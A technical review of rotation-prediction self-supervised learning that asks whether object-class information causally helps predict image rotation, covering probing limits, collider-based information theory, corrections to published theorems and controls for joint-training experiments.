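# Adding or removing class information to test whether it helps another prediction task

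## What these experiments ask and how they are set up

A neural network trained for one prediction task often learns internal features that are useful for another. For example, a small classifier can tell cats from trucks using the features of a network trained to predict how far a photograph has been rotated. Information about the object's class might help the network predict the rotation, or it might be a by-product that has no effect on the prediction. To find out, researchers train one copy of the network with an extra signal that rewards class information in its features and another copy with a signal that penalises it, then compare how well the two predict the rotation.

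### The rotation puzzle

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, proposed rotation prediction as a way to learn from unlabelled photographs. They rotated every training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network, RotNet, to classify the copies by angle. The program that rotates each image also records the angle as its label, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Flipping and transposing the pixel grid produces these rotations exactly, so the network cannot identify the angle from resampling artefacts.

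Such a network has two parts. An encoder turns the input into a representation, the vector of numbers (features) from which the network makes its prediction. A head, usually one layer or a few, turns the representation into probabilities for the possible answers. A loss scores how far those probabilities are from the right answer, and training adjusts encoder and head to lower it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write a wide range of learning methods in this form, with rotation prediction as the case where the thing to predict is the transformation applied to the input. For a single image $x$ the RotNet loss is

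$$L_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{a} \log p(a \mid x_a),$$

where $a$ runs over the four angles, $x_a$ is the image turned by $a$, and $p(a \mid x_a)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct angle. Blind guessing gives a loss of $\log 4$, about 1.39, and confident correct answers bring it towards zero.

This loss has no term for objects. The angle is also independent of the object, since every photograph appears at all four angles. A person who knows only that a picture shows a horse has a one-in-four chance of naming the angle, the same as by guessing at random.

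Yet the features are good for recognising objects. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Gidaris and colleagues froze the first two blocks of a trained RotNet and trained a new third block on top to classify objects, which reached 91.16% accuracy. The same architecture reached 92.80% when trained on object labels from the start, and 72.50% when the first two blocks kept their random starting weights. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, used a different network and a stricter test, in which they trained only a single linear layer on the frozen representation. Object accuracy was above 60% after rotation training, compared with 34% for an untrained encoder. A small classifier like this, trained on a frozen representation to see what can be read from it, is called a probe.

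Gidaris and colleagues give an intuitive explanation. People photograph most things the right way up, so a network can find the angle by locating the object, working out what it is and comparing its pose with the usual one. They call the task "essentially impossible" without first learning to recognise object classes. Wang and colleagues give a more formal account, in which the class becomes informative about the angle once the image is given.

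Wang and colleagues tried seven image transformations as prediction tasks, and only rotation and vertical flipping gave features clearly better than an untrained encoder's. The other five were horizontal flipping, greyscale conversion, jigsaw scrambling, blurring and colour inversion. In *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (2020), rotation was the best of the compared training tasks on three groups of image collections but did worse than random initialisation on biological images, perhaps because many of them have no right way up.

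### Accuracies that rise and fall together

Gidaris and colleagues supported their explanation with two learning curves. Every 20 epochs (passes through the training data), they paused the rotation training and trained a new object classifier on RotNet's current features until the classifier stopped improving. Object accuracy rose along with rotation accuracy but levelled off early.

This is weak evidence that one accuracy depends on the other, because almost anything useful that a network learns about photographs improves with training, and two quantities that both improve will look related. The accuracies can also move in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues distorted the training images more heavily (crops, colour changes, blur), rotation accuracy on the training images fell from 99.98% to 83.26%, while a linear probe's object accuracy rose from 56.92% to 59.06%.

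Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, found a much tighter relation by holding the network fixed and varying the test images. They trained one network jointly on object classification and rotation prediction, with a shared encoder and a separate head for each task. They then tested it on 500 versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, altered by changes such as blur, noise, colour or sharpness. Across these versions, accuracy on the two tasks had a nearly linear relation, with a correlation of 0.977. The correlation was 0.883 for twelve classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 0.918 for one network on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Across five network architectures on CIFAR-10, the correlation averaged 0.983, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

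Deng and colleagues wanted to estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images, which requires only that it correlate with rotation accuracy. Their explanation for the correlation does not require the rotation head to use class information. Both heads use the same features, and unfamiliar kinds of images degrade those features, which lowers both accuracies. Two other results in the study support this reading. First, replacing rotation with a jigsaw task also gave correlations above 0.95, even though adding the jigsaw task lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points. Tasks can evidently interfere with each other during training and still have correlated accuracies at test time. Second, the correlation does not hold across architectures. On the unaltered test images, ResNet-44 classified objects better than VGG-19 (93.73% against 92.51%) but predicted rotation worse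 (88.81% against 92.07%). Over all five architectures, the correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.04, though five is a small sample.

Researchers use the term "auxiliary task" in different ways. Deng and colleagues call rotation prediction the auxiliary task because they added it to an object classifier. In self-supervised learning, which trains networks on labels generated from the data themselves, rotation prediction is the main training task. Researchers in that field usually call it a pretext task, as *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) does, but sometimes an auxiliary one. Studies of probing use "auxiliary task" for whatever the probe predicts. To avoid confusion, this report uses "target task" for the prediction task whose performance the researchers measure, and "intervened label" for the label whose information they add or remove. In the central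 experiment by Wang and colleagues, rotation prediction is the target task and object class is the intervened label.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Correlated accuracies are poor evidence that the head uses class information, and a probe doesn't settle the question either. A probe shows that the information is present in the representation, but information can be left over from earlier processing without any later computation using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists "the model uses" a property among the claims that probing cannot support.

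In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can detect a property that is useless for the task a network was trained on. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They then probed the trained encoders for tense on a separate set of sentences in both tenses. For one encoder, probe accuracy was 82.79%, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.93% for the same encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, where tense varies.

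Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial version of the task, where only the first letter of each string mattered, they inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A classifier trained on the resulting representations detected this irrelevant letter with 90.3% accuracy.

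The image results are ambiguous in the same way. An untrained encoder already gives 34% object accuracy in the linear test, so some of the readable class information does not come from rotation training. In a four-block RotNet, object accuracy peaks at 89.06% when Gidaris and colleagues use the features after the second block, and falls to 61.73% after the fourth, the block closest to the rotation head. They suppose that the later features have become specific to rotation. That would fit a network that identifies the object as a step toward predicting the angle, but it would fit equally well if the middle layers held general shape information that happens to separate the classes.

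Recent work on language models shows that a probe can read information from a model's internal activity even when the model makes little use of it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where the model answered wrongly, a linear probe recovered the right answer with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read people's birth years from the internal activity of the language model Llama-2-7B. The most accurate probe found a direction that barely affected the output. Replacing one person's value along that direction with another's moved the model's prediction no closer to the second person's birth decade. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights read the year less accurately, but the same swap along its direction roughly halved the distance between the prediction and that decade.

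Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. Only about 12% of the features with the most weight in the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Deleting these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. RotNet may still use object class to predict rotation, but testing this requires changing the class information and measuring the effect on rotation accuracy.

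### Three arms

The usual design trains the same architecture in three ways, called arms as in a medical trial. The baseline arm trains on the target task alone. The joint-training arm gives the encoder a second head that predicts the intervened label, and rewards the encoder when that head succeeds. The adversarial-suppression arm has the second head as well, and the head still learns to predict the label as well as it can, but the encoder now learns to make it fail. In outline, the encoder minimises

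$$L_{\text{target}} + w\,L_{\text{label}},$$

with $w = 0$ in the baseline, a positive $w$ in joint training and a negative $w$ in adversarial suppression. The researchers then compare performance on the target task. When Wang and colleagues did this for rotation and object class, rotation accuracy rose slightly with joint training and fell by more with suppression.

Comparing joint training with the baseline tests whether the target task benefits from more class information than the encoder picks up on its own. A gain suggests that it does. The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because the baseline encoder may already extract all the class information that helps, or it may have little room left to improve, as when a network already gets 99.98% of its training rotations right.

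Suppression experiments test whether a model can do the target task as well without information about the label. According to Ravichander and colleagues, if accuracy holds up while that information is suppressed, the task does not need it. A drop in accuracy does not show that the information was important, because the encoder may also have lost other features that go along with the class, or the competing loss may have made the task harder to learn. Style, meaning the features of an input that do not define its class, such as colour and texture in a photograph, can also affect the result. Wang and colleagues use it to explain why their network still predicted rotation fairly well even though training discouraged class information.

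Both comparisons assume that the intervention worked. A negative $w$ penalizes class information during training, but the class may still be perfectly decodable afterward. The design therefore needs a manipulation check to confirm, usually with a newly trained probe, that class information rose in one arm and fell in the other.

### Better learning or actual reliance

Each arm produces a new network, so comparing the arms can show whether a learner does better when class information is available during training. This is a separate question from whether a particular finished network relies on class information. For example, a finished network may depend heavily on object class even though a copy trained with class information suppressed predicts the angle just as well from other information. Or the finished network may not use class information that would have helped it.

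In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) rejected adversarial training because it retrains the encoder, and they wanted to study the behaviour of the original language model, BERT. They left the encoder unchanged and edited its representations so that a linear probe could no longer read a chosen property, an operation called erasure. Before erasure, a probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy. Removing this information changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see in the input from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, cut the same accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%.

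The phrase-boundary result concerns only the last step, from the final representation to the predicted word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by that point. A BERT trained from the start without access to phrase boundaries might well predict words worse, but only an intervention during training could show this.

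## Why class information can help predict something independent of class

Two independent variables, such as the rotation angle and the object's class, can become dependent once someone observes something that both affect. Statisticians call this explaining away, and Wang and colleagues base their theory of rotation prediction on it.

### The image as a collider

The causal diagram has six variables. Three describe the original photograph: the object's class $C$, its style $S$, and its intrinsic orientation, meaning the way the object already faced or leaned. The fourth is the applied rotation $A$, which the training program draws at random. All four influence the image $X$ that the network receives, and the encoder computes the representation $Z$ from $X$.

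A variable with several arrows pointing into it is called a collider. Wang and colleagues use a car accident as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road is icy on 10% of days, the brakes fail on 10% of days, the two are independent, and an accident happens whenever at least one of them occurs. Accidents then happen on 19% of days. On a day with an accident, the probability of ice is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If a mechanic finds that the brakes had failed, the probability of ice drops back to 10%, because the brake failure already explains the accident. If nobody knows whether there was an accident, knowing the state of the brakes doesn't help predict whether the road was icy.

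In the rotation task, the image corresponds to the accident. Someone who sees a long shape lying flat cannot tell whether the program turned the picture. If the shape is a lamp post, the program probably turned the picture by 90 or 270 degrees, but if it is a canoe, the picture is probably upright or upside down. Wang and colleagues' Lemma 1 states the general point that $A$ and $C$ are independent but become dependent given $X$, and also given $Z$, which retains some information about both from $X$.

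Theorem 1 turns this into a claim about prediction. Let $H(A \mid X)$ be the conditional entropy of the angle, the average number of bits of information about $A$ that someone who sees $X$ still lacks. With four equally likely angles and no image, the figure is 2 bits, which is the $\log 4$ of the rotation loss in different units. No predictor that works from $X$ can get its average loss below $H(A \mid X)$. Knowing the class as well lowers this floor by

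$$I(A;C \mid X) = H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, C).$$

Wang and colleagues call the gain a synergy between predicting the transformation and recognising the class. Synergy has a precise meaning in partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two variables give about a third. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) lists four non-negative parts: what only the first variable provides, what only the second provides, what both provide redundantly, and the synergy, which is the remainder. Here the class alone provides no information about the angle, so its unique part and the redundant part are both zero. The synergy therefore equals $I(A;C \mid X)$.

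### Two worked examples

Let $A$ and $C$ be two independent fair coins, each scored 0 or 1, and let the "image" be their sum, $X = A + C$. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both coins. A sum of 1, which comes up half the time, leaves $A$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $H(A \mid X) = \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ bit. If we also know $C$, we can subtract it from the sum to get $A$, so $H(A \mid X, C) = 0$. The synergy is 0.5 bit, half of the entropy of $A$.

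Now let $A$ take four values (0 to 3, for the rotations) and $C$ ten (0 to 9, for the classes), all equally likely. There are 40 combinations. Twenty-eight of them give a sum between 3 and 9, and each of those sums is compatible with all four rotations, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty. Six combinations give a sum compatible with three rotations, four give a sum compatible with two, and two give a sum that settles the rotation. On average,

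$$H(A \mid X) = \frac{28 \times 2 + 6 \times \log_2 3 + 4 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{40} \approx 1.74 \text{ bits.}$$

Subtracting the class from the sum removes all of this uncertainty, so the synergy is about 1.74 of the 2 bits. Knowing the class as well as the sum raises the accuracy of the best guess from 32.5% to 100%.

The result depends on the image not revealing the angle directly. If the camera printed the date in the corner of every photograph, the image would contain $A$ as well as $A + C$, so $H(A \mid X)$ would be zero and there would be no synergy. If the date were legible in a random 90% of pictures, the synergy would shrink to a tenth, about 0.17 bit.

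Features that all classes share can reveal the angle without class information, just as a date stamp can. In the sum $A + C$, each class has its own zero point, so the angle can't be determined without knowing the class. In real photographs, however, the sky is usually above the ground, whether the object is a horse or a truck, so a network that finds the sky can usually infer the angle without identifying the object. The size of the synergy therefore depends on how much upright pictures of different classes differ in the features that reveal the angle.

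Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, report a result consistent with this explanation. They trained RotNet on CIFAR-10 with increasingly heavy distortion of the training images, and classified objects by comparing each test image's representation with those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. Object accuracy rose from 44.8% without distortion to 64.6% with random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and occasional greyscale. These distortions make position and colour less reliable cues, which could push the encoder towards recognising objects. But rotation accuracy on test images also rose, from 90.2% to 95.0%, so the distortions may simply have made the network generalise better.

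### When the image already shows the class

The theory has a difficulty that the toy examples hide. A sum of 5 is compatible with four different classes, so being told the class is news. A clear photograph of a horse is compatible with one. If the image fully determines the class, then $C$ is a function of $X$, the label adds nothing to the image, and

$$H(A \mid X, C) = H(A \mid X), \qquad I(A;C \mid X) = 0.$$

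This is an exception to Lemma 1. Conditioning on a collider usually makes its causes dependent, but it doesn't when the collider is an image that determines the class. Most photographs in a standard collection nearly determine the class, since people can name the object in them.

The synergy cannot exceed $H(A \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the angle that remains once the image is known. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on entropy, gives a rough upper bound on this uncertainty. With four angles and the 95.0% test accuracy that Dangovski and colleagues measured, the bound is about 0.37 bit. So for CIFAR-10 the class label could add at most about 0.37 bit to the information in the full image, far below 1.74 bits, and possibly nothing.

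The claim can still hold if we condition on the representation instead of the image, because the encoder may discard the class. Suppose the image in the two-coin example also shows the class separately, so that $X$ is the pair $(A + C,\; C)$. The image then determines both $A$ and $C$, and the synergy given $X$ is zero. If the encoder keeps only the sum, the synergy given $Z$ is 0.5 bit again. Keeping the class too would let the head predict $A$ perfectly, so the rotation loss would favor an encoder that keeps it.

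The same example also shows that a representation can support the target task without containing class information. The encoder could do the subtraction itself and output $A$, which is perfect for the target task and contains no class information because $A$ and $C$ are independent. The rotation loss rewards anything that makes the angle easy to read from $Z$, whether or not that includes class information. A network might also use the class in its middle layers and drop it before the last layer, which is one reading of RotNet's layer-by-layer results. Li and colleagues are noncommittal, writing that such training encourages the representation to keep "semantic and geometric cues that make the applied transformation identifiable".

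### Usable information

The other explanation uses a different definition of information from Shannon's. Shannon's measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who therefore already knows anything the image determines. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's sense the message contains the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but an analyst who cannot break the code learns nothing from it.

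Their alternative, V-information, starts from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the observer is able to use (all linear classifiers, say, or all networks of a given design). The family must allow its members to ignore their input. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any member can reach,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right],$$

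where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true value of $Y$ after seeing $X$. The V-information from $X$ to $Y$ is the drop in this loss compared with predicting blind:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. By the data processing inequality, no computation on $X$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. With a smaller family of predictors, however, computation can increase V-information, as decryption does for the analyst. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly states that features create no new information but can make existing information more usable.

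To ask what the class adds to an existing representation, one needs a conditional version. *Conditional probing* (2021) supplies it, and for the rotation task it reads

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to A \mid Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid Z, C).$$

Researchers can estimate this by training two rotation predictors on the same frozen representation and comparing their losses. One predictor also receives the class label, while the other receives a constant in its place.

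This makes the argument work for clear photographs. Suppose the image in the coin example shows the sum together with an encrypted copy of the class. Shannon's synergy is zero because the image determines the class, but for predictors that cannot decrypt the copy, the class label adds 0.5 bit of information. A photograph of a horse is similar. The class is in the pixels, but a network needs a lot of computation to extract it, and the label can help until the network has done so.

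V-information does not guarantee that the class helps. Xu and colleagues prove that independent variables have zero V-information, but the converse fails for restricted families of predictors. For linear regression, one of their special cases, V-information is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear fit explains, and $R^2$ can be zero for strongly dependent variables. Lemma 3, which Wang and colleagues use to extend their theory to V-information, is therefore wrong to claim that V-information is zero if and only if the variables are independent.

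*Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (Jeon, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses a picture of the crater illusion, in which the same lunar surface looks like a crater or a dome depending on where the viewer thinks the light comes from. Suppose the light always comes from the top of the original photograph, half the photographs show domes and half show craters, and the program turns a random half of them upside down. An upright dome is bright on its upper side, and an upright crater is bright on its lower side. Turning the picture upside down reverses this. If a bright upper side ($U$), a dome ($C$) and an upright picture ($A$) each count as $+1$, and their opposites as $-1$, then $A = U \times C$.

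Neither the bright side nor the class alone gives any information about the rotation, but together they determine it, so the synergy is the full 1 bit. A linear predictor that receives both $U$ and $C$ still does no better than chance, because no weighted sum of them correlates with their product. A head with one hidden layer could easily learn the product, so a null result with a linear head would not show that the class was irrelevant.

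### Two theorems that prove less than they seem to

Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues relates the amount of information that the representation holds about the angle to the amount it holds about the class. They print it with a minus sign before the last term, but their proof yields a plus:

$$I(Z;A) \le I(Z;C) + I(X;A \mid C).$$

The printed inequality, with its minus sign, is false for the two coins. When $Z = X = A + C$, $I(Z;A)$ and $I(Z;C)$ are both 0.5 bit and $I(X;A \mid C)$ is 1 bit, so the inequality would require 0.5 to be at most $-0.5$.

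The representation $Z$ holds at least as much information about the angle $A$ and class $C$ together as about the angle alone. This joint information is the sum of $I(Z;C)$ and $I(Z;A \mid C)$. Because the encoder computes $Z$ from $X$, the second term cannot exceed $I(X;A \mid C)$, which gives the corrected inequality.

Rearranging the bound gives a minimum on class information: $I(Z;C)$ must be at least $I(Z;A) - I(X;A \mid C)$. This does not prove that a good rotation predictor has to carry class information, because $I(X;A \mid C)$ is large whenever the angle is easy to predict from $X$ once the class is known. In the example with four rotations and ten classes, it is 2 bits. $Z$ can hold at most 2 bits about the angle, so the minimum is zero or less. An encoder that outputs only the angle meets the bound exactly, with no class information.

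Wang and colleagues' discussion of the theorem obscures this, because it equates $I(X;A \mid C)$ with $H(A \mid X, C)$, the uncertainty that remains once image and class are known. For four equally likely rotations, the correct relation is

$$I(X;A \mid C) = 2 - H(A \mid X, C) \text{ bits,}$$

so one quantity is large when the other is small. If they really were equal, the bound would demand the most class information exactly where the class helps most. As things stand, it demands the least there.

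Theorem 2 has a narrower gap. The proof of its lower bound assumes at least as many transformations as classes, but the central experiment has four rotations and ten classes, so the theorem as proved does not cover rotation prediction on CIFAR-10. The effect persists outside the proven range, at least in a model where every class has its own zero point. That model gives the figure of 1.74 bits, and the same calculation with 1,000 classes gives almost the full 2 bits.

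### Which transformations should benefit

The theory is more useful for judging which prediction tasks will teach a network about objects. Class information can help only if the network is uncertain about the transformation when given the image alone, and knowing the class reduces that uncertainty.

Rotation and vertical flipping plausibly meet both conditions, because most classes have a usual way up and what counts as upright looks different for each class. Horizontal flipping fails the second condition. Horses face left about as often as right, so knowing that a picture shows a horse doesn't help a viewer tell whether it has been flipped. Greyscale fails the first condition, since a program can detect it by checking whether the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal. Blur also fails the first, because the lack of sharp edges reveals it in any picture.

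It is less clear whether class information helps with jigsaw scrambling and colour inversion. Information about what a truck looks like should help a network put the pieces of a truck image back in order, and identifying an animal as a frog should help it detect that the frog's colours are inverted. But a network may be able to do these tasks without recognising the object, by using mismatched edges between the pieces or the typical colours of sky and skin.

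The table lists these expectations next to Wang and colleagues' results for the seven transformations and the results of an earlier comparison of the same seven. In the earlier comparison, Dangovski and colleagues added each prediction task to SimCLR, a contrastive method that trains an encoder to give similar representations to distorted copies of one photograph and different representations to different photographs.

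| Transformation | Should the class help identify it? | Features after training on it alone (Wang and colleagues) | Effect of adding it to SimCLR (Dangovski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (four angles) | Yes | Clearly better than untrained | Helped |
| Vertical flip | Yes | Clearly better than untrained | Helped |
| Horizontal flip | No | No clear gain | Did not help |
| Greyscale | No | No clear gain | Did not help |
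| Blur | No | No clear gain | Helped |
| Jigsaw | Unclear | No clear gain | Helped |
| Colour inversion | Unclear | No clear gain | Helped |

The results for training alone match every definite expectation. This is encouraging, but the entries in the "should" column are judgements, and it is easy to find a low-level cue after the fact for any transformation that failed. Measuring the conditional V-information for each transformation beforehand would make the test fairer.

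The disagreement over blur, jigsaw and colour inversion need not count against the theory, because the two studies tested different things. SimCLR already learns a good deal about objects. An extra task can improve its features by preserving detail that contrastive training would otherwise discard, whether or not knowing the class helps with that task. For the same reason, the gains from adding rotation to SimCLR are only indirect evidence of synergy. On CIFAR-10, adding rotation raised a linear probe's object accuracy modestly, from 92.0% to 94.1%. When Dangovski and colleagues instead trained the encoder to ignore rotation, accuracy fell to 86.3%.

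Dangovski and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: useful transformations disturb the natural setting of the data. Rotation does this because photographs are normally upright, but horizontal flipping doesn't because mirrored photographs look just as natural. The explanation also fits blur, jigsaw and colour inversion, which helped in their experiments. It is harder to reconcile with greyscale, which did not help even though it removes a colour photograph's natural colours.

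They tried the idea on photonic crystals, materials whose repeating structure controls light. The network had to predict a physical property of the crystal from an image of one repeating cell. In one dataset the shape always sat in the centre of the cell, so they added the task of predicting whether the image had been shifted by half a cell. With a frozen encoder, the average relative error fell from 1.237% to 1.165%. A network can detect such a shift by locating the shape without identifying it. If this network did that, the extra task improved the features with little or no explaining away.

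Dangovski and colleagues call their method "crucial" on Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs. This is another puzzle, because many flowers look much the same however they are rotated, so knowing the class should help little in predicting rotation. Stems, light and background may show which way is up, but then it is unclear why the network would need to know the species.

### Extensions since 2024

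Rotation prediction by itself is no longer a leading way to train image encoders. Wang, Quercia and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* that methods that match different versions of the same image have overtaken it. Newer work therefore mostly combines the two kinds of training. This work extends the idea that class and transformation depend on each other more than it disputes that idea.

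Jeon and colleagues argue from the crater illusion that the dependence goes in both directions. Earlier methods gave the encoder two separate heads, one for features that stay the same under transformation and one for features that change with it. Jeon and colleagues found that these heads learn much of the same information, and they let the two tasks share parts of their heads instead. Averaged over eleven image collections, their best version reached 71.23% accuracy with a linear probe, compared with 69.72% for EquiMod, a method with separate heads. This is evidence that the two tasks use common features. It is not direct evidence of synergy, which concerns what the class adds to the prediction of one particular transformation. The crater example illustrates synergy but does not measure it.

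If the dependence runs both ways, orientation should also help with recognising the class. Measured by Shannon information, the two benefits are equal, because swapping $A$ and $C$ leaves $I(A;C \mid X)$ unchanged. V-information lacks this symmetry, so one direction could be much easier for a network to exploit than the other. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests the direction from orientation to class by comparing two versions of an image classifier whose architecture handles quarter turns exactly. One version keeps the orientation of its features up to the final prediction, and the other discards it. With identical parameters, the version that kept orientation was 4.97 percentage points more accurate.

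That result fits the theory, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. Test photographs are mostly upright, and in upright photographs the direction of a feature can be a clue to the class. For example, a horizontal bar is more likely to be part of a ship than of a lamp post. A classifier that discards orientation loses this clue, whether or not it could have worked out how far a picture had been rotated.

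*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) takes up the original direction in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It hypothesises that these models identify rotations more from what they have learned about typical images than from geometry, and tests them on images ranging from sparse sketches to photographs and abstract art. These images differ in how recognisable their content is, but also in texture, colour and background. To isolate the effect of class information, researchers have to keep the images the same and change what the encoder learns about them.

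## Adding class information by joint training

The test adds class information through joint training, a form of multi-task learning. The usual layout is a shared encoder with one head per task, which *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) traces to a 1993 paper by Rich Caruana.

### One encoder, two heads

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the encoder. The rotation head had two layers with 2,048 hidden units between them, and the class head was a single linear layer. At each training step the program crops, sometimes mirrors, and rotates a batch of images. Both heads make a prediction from the same representation $Z$, and training lowers the sum

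$$L = L_{\text{rot}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{cls}}.$$

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Each head learns only from its own loss. The encoder's weights $\theta$ receive both gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{rot}} + 0.5\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cls}}.$$

The rotation head never receives the class label. The labels can affect its predictions only by changing $Z$.

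Each task's effect on the encoder depends on its weight and on how badly the network does at it. The training signal from each head is proportional to its error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the rotation head gives the right angle a probability of 0.97 while the class head gives the right class only 0.10, the errors on the right answers are 0.03 and 0.90. With a weight of 0.5 on the class task, the class error is still 15 times as large. The weighted class loss also depends on the number of classes. Before any learning, it is about 1.15 with ten classes and 2.30 with a hundred, while the rotation loss is about 1.39 in both cases. The same weight of 0.5 can therefore have different effects on different collections of images.

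In the baseline arm, Wang and colleagues kept the class head but stopped its gradient from reaching the encoder. The head still learns to predict the class from $Z$, but the encoder learns only from the rotation task. Both arms have the same architecture, and the baseline head serves as a probe throughout training. A newly trained probe is still needed for the manipulation check, because the encoder keeps changing while the head is learning.

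They say they chose the weight of 0.5 because class features can be shown to help rotation prediction at that weight. So the slight gain they found with joint training is weaker evidence than a gain at a weight fixed in advance would have been.

### What else the second loss changes

Adding a second loss can change rotation accuracy even if class information doesn't help predict rotation. The table lists five ways this could happen and a control for each.

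| Side effect | How it could change rotation accuracy | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Learning any true label may improve general image features | An unrelated label with as many values |
| Regularisation | Fitting two tasks may leave less room for memorising quirks of the training images | Class labels shuffled among the images |
| Easier optimisation | The extra gradient may speed up learning | A second copy of the rotation loss, and an equal training budget long enough for both arms to level off |
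| Competition for capacity | Class features may displace features that rotation needs | The unrelated label again, with encoders of several widths |
| Conflicting gradients | Updates for the class may undo updates for the rotation | A sweep of the weight |

For CIFAR-10, one could create an unrelated label by tinting each image, in every arm of the experiment, with a colour chosen at random from a set of ten. One arm would train its second head on the class and another on the tint. Both labels are true, readable from the image and equally varied, so a larger gain from the class would be hard to attribute to extra supervision in general. The labels aren't perfectly matched, because a tint is much easier to recognise than a class. Wang and colleagues report no run with shuffled or unrelated labels.

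Easier optimisation is partly a confound and partly the effect we want to measure. One reason Ruder gives for the success of joint training is "eavesdropping", in which a network learns a feature through one task that would have been hard to learn through the other. If the encoder learns the shape of a horse from the class loss, and the rotation head then uses that shape, class information has helped rotation prediction. The control with two copies of the rotation loss separates this help from the effect of a larger gradient.

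### Meaningless and unrelated labels

*ALOHA* (2019) reports unusually thorough controls for a network that detects malicious software. The training set had about 8.8 million files. Besides whether a file was malicious, the network learned to predict individual antivirus vendors' verdicts, the number of vendors that flagged the file, and tags such as "ransomware". Each extra loss had a weight of 0.1. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one harmless file in 100,000, the network caught 42.7% of malicious files when trained without the extra labels and 73.5% when trained with all of them, averaged over five runs.

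The researchers then replaced the useful labels with three that added no information. One was effectively random (whether a hash of the file was odd or even), another was a second copy of the main label, and the third was the main label recast as a number to predict. None improved detection significantly, and the numerical version seemed to harm it. So neither regularisation nor a larger gradient explains the gain from the useful labels.

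This result is encouraging but incomplete evidence for rotation and class. *ALOHA*'s main label came from applying a cut-off to a count of vendor verdicts, so the vendor labels were a more detailed version of the target, whereas object class is independent of rotation. The random label was also a weak control. The network ended up outputting a constant 0.5 for it, so the label can have had little lasting effect on the encoder. A network trained for 200 epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 might memorise shuffled labels, which could damage the features.

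*How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?* (2021) proposes finding a pair of tasks in which one helps the other, then corrupting a growing share of the helper's labels and measuring performance on the helped task each time. If the gain in rotation accuracy shrank steadily as more class labels became wrong, that would link the gain to the content of the labels. If accuracy fell below the baseline, that would show that the noise itself was harmful.

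Joint training with unrelated labels can reduce accuracy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Purified Feature Representations from Task-irrelevant Labels*, trained networks to recognise facial expressions, alone or jointly with hair colour, and tested them on faces from other collections. Adding hair colour lowered average accuracy over six pairs of collections from 40.61% to 40.42% for AlexNet, from 56.52% to 54.21% for ResNet34 and from 55.73% to 48.79% for VggNet19. The change varied widely between pairs. VggNet19's accuracy fell from 56.66% to 32.24% on one pair and rose by more than a percentage point on another.

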